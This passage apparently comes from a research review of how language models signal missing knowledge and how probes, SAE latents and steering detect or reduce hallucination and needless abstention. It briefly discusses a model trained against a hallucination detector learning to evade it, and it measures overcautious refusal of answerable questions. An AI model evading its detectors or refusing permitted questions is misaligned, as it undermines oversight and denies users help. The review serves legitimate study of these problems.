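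The questions developers choose could strongly affect when the model learns to abstain. If every example of abstention asks about recent events, a recent date predicts the right reply as well as missing knowledge does, and the model may learn to use the date. Something like this may have happened with Qwen3-1.7B, which abstained only on questions about events after its training cutoff, but this is a guess about training that its developers haven't described.

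Questions chosen because the model gets them wrong are harder to recognise from their wording, so an internal signal of missing knowledge would be more reliable. Many of these questions may also be about familiar names, because familiarity is one reason a model answers confidently. If so, a signal about the name alone wouldn't be enough, and training would reward the model for using any information it has about the particular fact.

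### The comparison between Llama and Qwen

Kazei found a difference that fits this account, using probes that predicted whether a reply would be correct rather than whether the model would abstain. The table shows the probes' margin over the best prompt-only baseline on PopQA and its range across 30 random samples, each with equal numbers of correct and incorrect replies.

| Model | Margin over the prompt (points) | Range |
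|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 20.6 to 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | 2.3 to 11.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 2.1 to 6.5 |

On TriviaQA, the margins were 21.3 points for Llama and 9.6 for the smaller Qwen. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because the larger Qwen has more parameters than Llama but does hardly any better than the smaller Qwen.

Llama's margin on PopQA was still 20.8 points when Kazei left out abstentions, so the probe seems to detect more than whether Llama is about to abstain. This had been a concern because Llama abstains far more often than Qwen and the test counted abstentions as incorrect replies. On average, on questions from other datasets, Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label, while the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse than that constant guess.

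Kazei considers the factuality stage the most plausible cause. The comparison supports this only weakly, because Llama and Qwen also differ in pretraining data, architecture and the rest of their fine-tuning. Kazei acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the training recipe. Llama 3.2 3B also came out after the Llama 3 report, so it may not have gone through the same stage. Gemma's failure to transfer suggests that including some abstention data isn't enough, though matched data might be.

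Another possibility is that Llama already had an unusually clear signal from pretraining, which fine-tuning then put to use. Running the same probes on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B would be a simple check. If the margin were already about 25 points there, the factuality stage couldn't be its source.

### What unfamiliar facts do to recall

Dimakopoulos and colleagues looked inside models as they learned new facts. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on short factual questions, using seven equally sized mixtures that ranged from all known facts to all unknown facts. After long training, Llama answered 33.3% of the evaluation questions correctly when trained only on facts it already knew, and 17.8% when trained only on facts it didn't. The other two models also lost about half their accuracy.

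They then searched existing sparse autoencoders for latents whose average activation rose or fell steadily across the seven mixtures. To be selected, a latent had to pass two statistical tests for a trend and rank among the 1,000 most changed in all 1,000 resamplings of the data. Between 0.5% and 2.2% of the latents qualified as rising or as falling.

Steering one of these latents partly reversed the damage. The best single latent raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, recovering about 39% of the loss. The best latents for Mistral and Gemma recovered about 38% and 21%. Of the questions that a model got right again with its best latents, 72–87% were ones that the version trained on known facts could also answer. Steering latents that hadn't changed during fine-tuning mostly lowered accuracy. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that part of the forgetting comes from losing access to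 facts that are still stored.

However, the latents may do something narrower than restore access to knowledge. Two of the most effective ones in Llama respond to places, and the largest gains were on questions about countries, countries of origin and capitals. Amplifying a latent for places could improve these answers simply by making the model more likely to name a place. The most effective steering strengths also took the latents well past their values in the undamaged model, so steering did not return the model to its earlier state. Dimakopoulos and colleagues say their results don't establish these latents as the mechanism of forgetting.

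The experiment had no abstention training and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. It therefore shows how fine-tuning can make a model worse at recalling facts, but not what the same training does to recognition or to the link between recognition and abstention. Both studies used the same public collection of autoencoders, so one could check whether Gemma's recognition latents are among those that change.

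### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

Many recent models get a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which they work through problems step by step and receive a reward for correct answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining earns nothing, while a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average. Even a poor guess is worth making. If a wrong answer instead costs c, guessing pays only when

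p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely than not to be right.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the effect one would expect from the simpler reward. They tested models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, most of which lack necessary details, rest on a false premise or have no agreed answer. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from. They abstained less even on maths problems, where reasoning models usually do better.

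The study also tracked abstention through the fine-tuning of Tülu 3, an open model series that starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and has a saved copy after each stage. Training on example replies and then on preferences between replies mostly increased appropriate abstention, but the first stage sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then reduced abstention.

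The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern, and uses a linear probe on the model's activations during reasoning to estimate whether a question is unanswerable. This suggests that the training weakens the signal's connection to abstention more than the signal itself. But noticing that a maths problem lacks a number is a different task from noticing that a name is unfamiliar, and may depend on a different signal.

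The choice of reward seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), standard reinforcement finetuning made models more likely to answer unanswerable maths problems. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable countered this with little loss of accuracy, but making 50% unanswerable could harm performance on ordinary problems. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a small model for abstaining and explaining what was missing, and both its abstention and its accuracy on answerable questions improved during training. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which tested questions about time, reinforcement learning improved abstention on the easier set, but on the harder set the model avoided abstaining and answered more of the unanswerable questions.

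Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and later reasoning models may not share the problem. GPT-5 mini, for example, abstained on about half the questions in the KGHaluBench comparison.

These studies measure how often a model abstains at different stages, and Tamoyan and colleagues followed a knowledge signal through pretraining, but neither kind of measurement shows when the signal begins to influence abstention. Removing the "unknown" direction from each checkpoint in the Tülu series would show when abstention starts to depend on it. The series suits this test because Ferrando and colleagues have already found recognition latents for its base model.

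## Using the internal signals to detect and reduce hallucination

Researchers could use a signal inside a model to detect answers that are likely to be false, or they could try to change the answer by changing the signal. Detection only requires the signal to correlate with errors, but an intervention works only if the signal affects what the model writes. Even then, the intervention may stop the model from answering questions it could have got right.

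### Predicting a wrong answer before it starts

The simplest detector is a single latent. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent for missing information in the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model, with an AUROC of 0.73.

With a cut-off tuned on separate questions, the latent reached an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of wrong answers that set off an alarm:

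F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If half of the answers were wrong, a detector that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. So the latent gives some information about upcoming errors, but it is a weak detector on its own.

Combining several signals works better. Nguyen and colleagues located the commit-abstain circuit by training a gate on each attention head and MLP. They then trained a neural network with four small hidden layers to estimate the probability that a question is answerable. Its inputs are the contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components to the commit-abstain margin just before the reply, plus summary figures such as their mean and extremes. The system abstains if the estimate falls below a threshold.

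The separate contributions can contain information that is lost in the margin, which is only their sum. For example, contributions of +2 and −2 have the same sum as two contributions of zero, but the network can distinguish these cases.

On average across ten models and three benchmarks, the policy chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own margins. A network of the same kind trained on random components from outside the circuit was right about 69% of the time, no better than the margins, so the gain seems to depend on the circuit.

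The policy reduced the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32.0% to 12.7%. Its effect on invented answers was probably much smaller. Before the change, the models answered 29.6% of the unanswerable questions. The average of the two initial rates matches the overall error rate of 30.8%, so the two kinds of question seem to count equally. If so, the new overall error rate of 18.6% means the models still answered about 24.5% of the unanswerable questions. Most of the improvement therefore comes from making overcautious models answer more.

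The strongest competing method was HaMI, another small network, which reads full activation vectors at tokens it learns to select. Its average accuracy was about 79%, and the circuit-based policy beat it in 20 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On two datasets that the policy wasn't trained on, its average accuracy was 92% (HotpotQA) and 76% (SelfAware), compared with 87% and 67% for the margin. These averages include two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The policy beat HaMI in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset on these two datasets.

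Unanswerable questions may be worded differently from ordinary ones, and the main comparison has no baseline that uses only the question text. Kazei's tests on other questions showed how well such a baseline can do. The policy's transfer to new datasets makes it less likely that it learned the quirks of one benchmark, but the new datasets don't focus on unfamiliar names either.

### HalluSAE

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a detector from 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 9B. They began by measuring how far the model's state strays from its state during a typical true answer. If a(x) holds the SAE activations and μ is their average over true answers, the distance is

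E(x) = ‖a(x) − μ‖²

Up to layer 22 of 42, the average distance was about the same for true and false answers. The gap then grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35, so Chen and colleagues looked for features only in those layers. They scored each feature by how strongly it favours the wrong answer's token over the right one's:

score = activation × direction · (output vector of wrong token − output vector of right token)

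They then trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, on the 100 features with the highest average scores.

The detector's AUROC was 0.929 on new questions from HaluEval, the benchmark it was trained on, and 0.804 on TriviaQA, a trivia set it was not trained on. HaloScope, the best of the eight competing methods, scored 0.844 and 0.789. The detector's lead shrinks from 8.5 points on HaluEval to 1.5 on TriviaQA, which suggests that part of its HaluEval result comes from fitting the benchmark.

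Chen and colleagues call the distance a potential energy and its growth a phase transition, but the physics seems to contribute little. A version with more features from all 42 layers scored 0.91 and 0.79. The choice of features mattered more, since random features from the same 13 layers scored only 0.76 and 0.68.

The features look narrow. The examples that most strongly activated one of them all gave 1993 as a wrong year, and another was linked to mix-ups such as Edison for Tesla. A feature that promotes a particular wrong answer differs from a signal that the model lacks the right one, so a high score here is weak evidence about entity recognition.

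### Flagging invented details in long answers

Many answers are several paragraphs long and mix true details with invented ones, so a single warning at the start isn't much use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it.

To train their probes, Obeso and colleagues needed to know which names, dates and citations in thousands of long answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The probes therefore learned from fairly noisy labels.

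The basic probe is linear and reads the residual stream about 95% of the way through the network. A detail's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Recall is the share of invented details caught when the detector wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

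| Method | AUROC, general questions | Recall, general questions | AUROC, medical questions | Recall, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how spread out several sampled answers are once they are grouped by meaning. Both probes clearly outperformed these methods on long answers, though neither probe had been trained on the medical questions.

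An AUROC of 0.90 still allows many false alarms. Suppose an answer contains 60 checkable details, 12 of them invented. The best probe would catch about 9 of the 12 invented details and wrongly flag about 5 of the 48 true ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong.

Each model's probe also detected inventions in text written by the other four models, with an AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe detects a private signal that the writer lacks a fact, because a model reading another model's text can only use its own knowledge. Probes on larger models were better detectors, which fits the explanation that the probes rely on what the reading model knows. Recognition may still be involved, but it would have to happen in the model reading the text.

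The probes may also detect more than invented names. On maths problems, where there are no names to invent, the linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.86.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, on the grounds that a linear probe captures only shallow patterns. The gain may be modest. In the commit-abstain study, which used a different task, logistic regression gained 10.6 points and a neural network gained 12.2 on the same inputs.

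*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores each step of a long chain of reasoning and keeps a running estimate of whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. Both the step scores and the running estimate are over 87% accurate. About 40,000 of the 200,000 steps in the paper's data contain hallucinations. If the test steps had the same mix, a detector that never flagged a step would be about 80% accurate on single steps.

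### Whether features that predict errors also cause them

If a feature causes wrong answers, turning it down should correct some of them. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small Gemma 3 models, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. This format makes the effect easy to measure as the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters.

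SAE features at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. But a feature can predict errors because it responds to something incidental, such as a hard topic or a layout that the model handles badly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore varied the layout and the order of the options, and discarded features that depended heavily on the answer's letter, layout, order or wording. After further selection, they had 55 features, which they changed one at a time by setting each to zero, its average or a higher value.

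Across about 41,000 such changes at the tokens of the question or the options, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. The selected features had more influence than random ones, correcting 0.189% of initially wrong answers compared with 0.058%. But the direction of the effect wasn't stable when the layout or the order of the options changed. These features can apparently change the answer when the decision is close, but not reliably toward the right one.

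Features could still cause errors as a group, even if changing one of them does very little. But reversing the features that a good detector uses won't necessarily reduce those errors.

The study also adapted the HalluSAE method to its own models and questions. The features this method selected predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for random features, a far smaller advantage than in the original experiments. Changing the selected features moved the answer logits about eleven times as much as changing the study's own features at the same position, but of 3,650 changes, only 5 corrected a wrong answer and 9 made a correct answer wrong.

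Of the HalluSAE features, 95.5% failed the test for incidental influences. The test is strict, since a feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four such influences. If the four rankings were independent, about 59% of all features would fail (1 − 0.8⁴). The adaptation also used fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, so the result weakens the causal interpretation of HalluSAE more than it weakens the original detection scores.

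### Trading invented answers for needless abstentions

An intervention that makes a model abstain more will nearly always reduce hallucination. Suppose a model gets 100 questions and has the facts for 60 of them. It answers 54 of those correctly and declines 6. Of the other 40, it declines 10 and invents answers to 30. Now suppose that steering changes these results as follows:

| | Right answers | Needless abstentions | Invented answers | Proper abstentions |
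|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 54 | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| After steering | 36 | 24 | 10 | 30 |

Steering cuts invented answers by two-thirds, but it also removes a third of the right answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and an invented one loses c points, the score goes from 54 − 30c to 36 − 10c, so steering raises the score only if c is above 0.9. The penalty may well be that high for medical advice but not for a pub quiz.

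*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives a more extreme example. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Per 100 questions, the first gives 0.05 wrong answers but only about 5 right ones, and the second gives 8 wrong answers and 72 right ones. The paper favours leaving the model unchanged and applying a threshold to a separate confidence score, because developers can then set the threshold differently for each use, whereas training a model to abstain fixes how often it answers.

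Obeso and colleagues tried a threshold of this kind on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Whenever a token's score passed the threshold, the system stopped writing and replied that it didn't know. Without the monitor, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got less than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucination meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They consider this tradeoff impractical for real use and say the probes are not yet reliable enough for production.

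Amplifying the abstention-promoting components had a similar drawback in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, where it reduced hallucinated answers but increased refusals of answerable questions by about as much. The classifier trained on the circuit's activity did better because it changed which questions the model declined, instead of making the model more likely to decline every question.

A gate can make steering more selective. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, steered LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about images, and tested it on answerable and unanswerable questions. They looked for SAE features that were more active when the model correctly abstained than when it correctly answered, and for features with the opposite pattern. At a chosen layer they then added

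g(x) · α · (v_A − v_C)

Here v_A is the sum of the directions of the top three abstention features, v_C is the same sum for the answering features, and α sets the steering strength. The gate g(x) ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with the activation of the model's own abstention features, so a question that barely activates them gets almost no steering.

Hasanov and colleagues score the trade-off between answerable and unanswerable questions with a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. A model that handles 90% of answerable questions well but only 10% of unanswerable ones scores 18%, while one that handles 60% of each scores 60%. On UNK-VQA, a benchmark of unanswerable image questions, steering beat methods that reject answers after the model has given them. On the second benchmark, steering worked best when the image or the options didn't fit the question. When the right option was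 missing, rejecting uncertain answers was still competitive.

In a text-only test on the small model Qwen3.5-2B, steering helped most on maths problems and less on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several documents. The features came from unanswerable maths problems, so the smaller gain on MuSiQue may mean they don't carry over well to other reasons for abstaining. The gate also depends on abstention features already being active. If a familiar name has suppressed them, as in Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy, a gate like this would not correct the error.

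Even for invented names, the best signal for detection may not be the best one for control. Che and Li cite an audit by Galeone and colleagues (2026) in which the direction that detected fabricated entities could differ from the one that steered refusals. Vicentino's experiments on Qwen also suggest this, because steering a recognition latent did not align the model's abstentions with what it knew.

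### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train a model instead of steering it. They started with Gemma 3 12B and the kind of long answers that Obeso and colleagues had studied. One probe identifies each factual claim, and another estimates whether it is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

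The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model hallucinating less before any corrections. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting them into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have reduced hallucinations in the rest of the answer. With the same monitor and inserted corrections, the original model hallucinated roughly 31% less, so about half of the benefit didn't need the new training.

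A model could also reduce its hallucination count by making fewer claims. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer without inserted corrections, almost the same as the original's 63.6. With corrections, it made 59.1, a 7% drop that is too small to explain the 58% reduction in hallucinations.

The effect on true claims is less clear. With inserted corrections, the monitor caught 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of its alarms were correct. About one alarm in seven therefore made the model reconsider a true claim, and if the model withdrew that claim, a count of hallucinations wouldn't show it. The same grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the training data and scored the results, so any systematic errors in its grading would affect both.

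Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations the training couldn't change. They found no sign of evasion but acknowledge that longer training might produce it. The probe rewards cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. This was an experiment on an open model, not a product in use.

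### False claims inside abstentions

Nearly all of these measures count an abstention as a success if the model lacked the answer, even though a reply can decline the question and still invent something. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions from models asked about made-up concepts in PhantomBench. In 23 of them, the model made specific claims about related concepts, and web searches showed that 11 of those 23 (17.2% of all 64) contained something false or non-existent. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%.

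A reply that abstains can still contain invented claims. Some abstentions assume that the user has misspelled a real term and describe that term instead, and others guess at a meaning from the parts of the name. A grader that looks only for a stock phrase, or only at the first token, would count these replies as abstentions and miss the invented claims that follow.

Robertson and colleagues recommend "constructive abstention," in which the model declines to answer but explains where to find reliable information. This would make abstentions more useful, but it would also give the model more chances to get names and sources wrong. One way to catch these errors would be to run token-level probes like Obeso and colleagues' on the abstentions, since those probes score each detail whether or not the reply answers the question.
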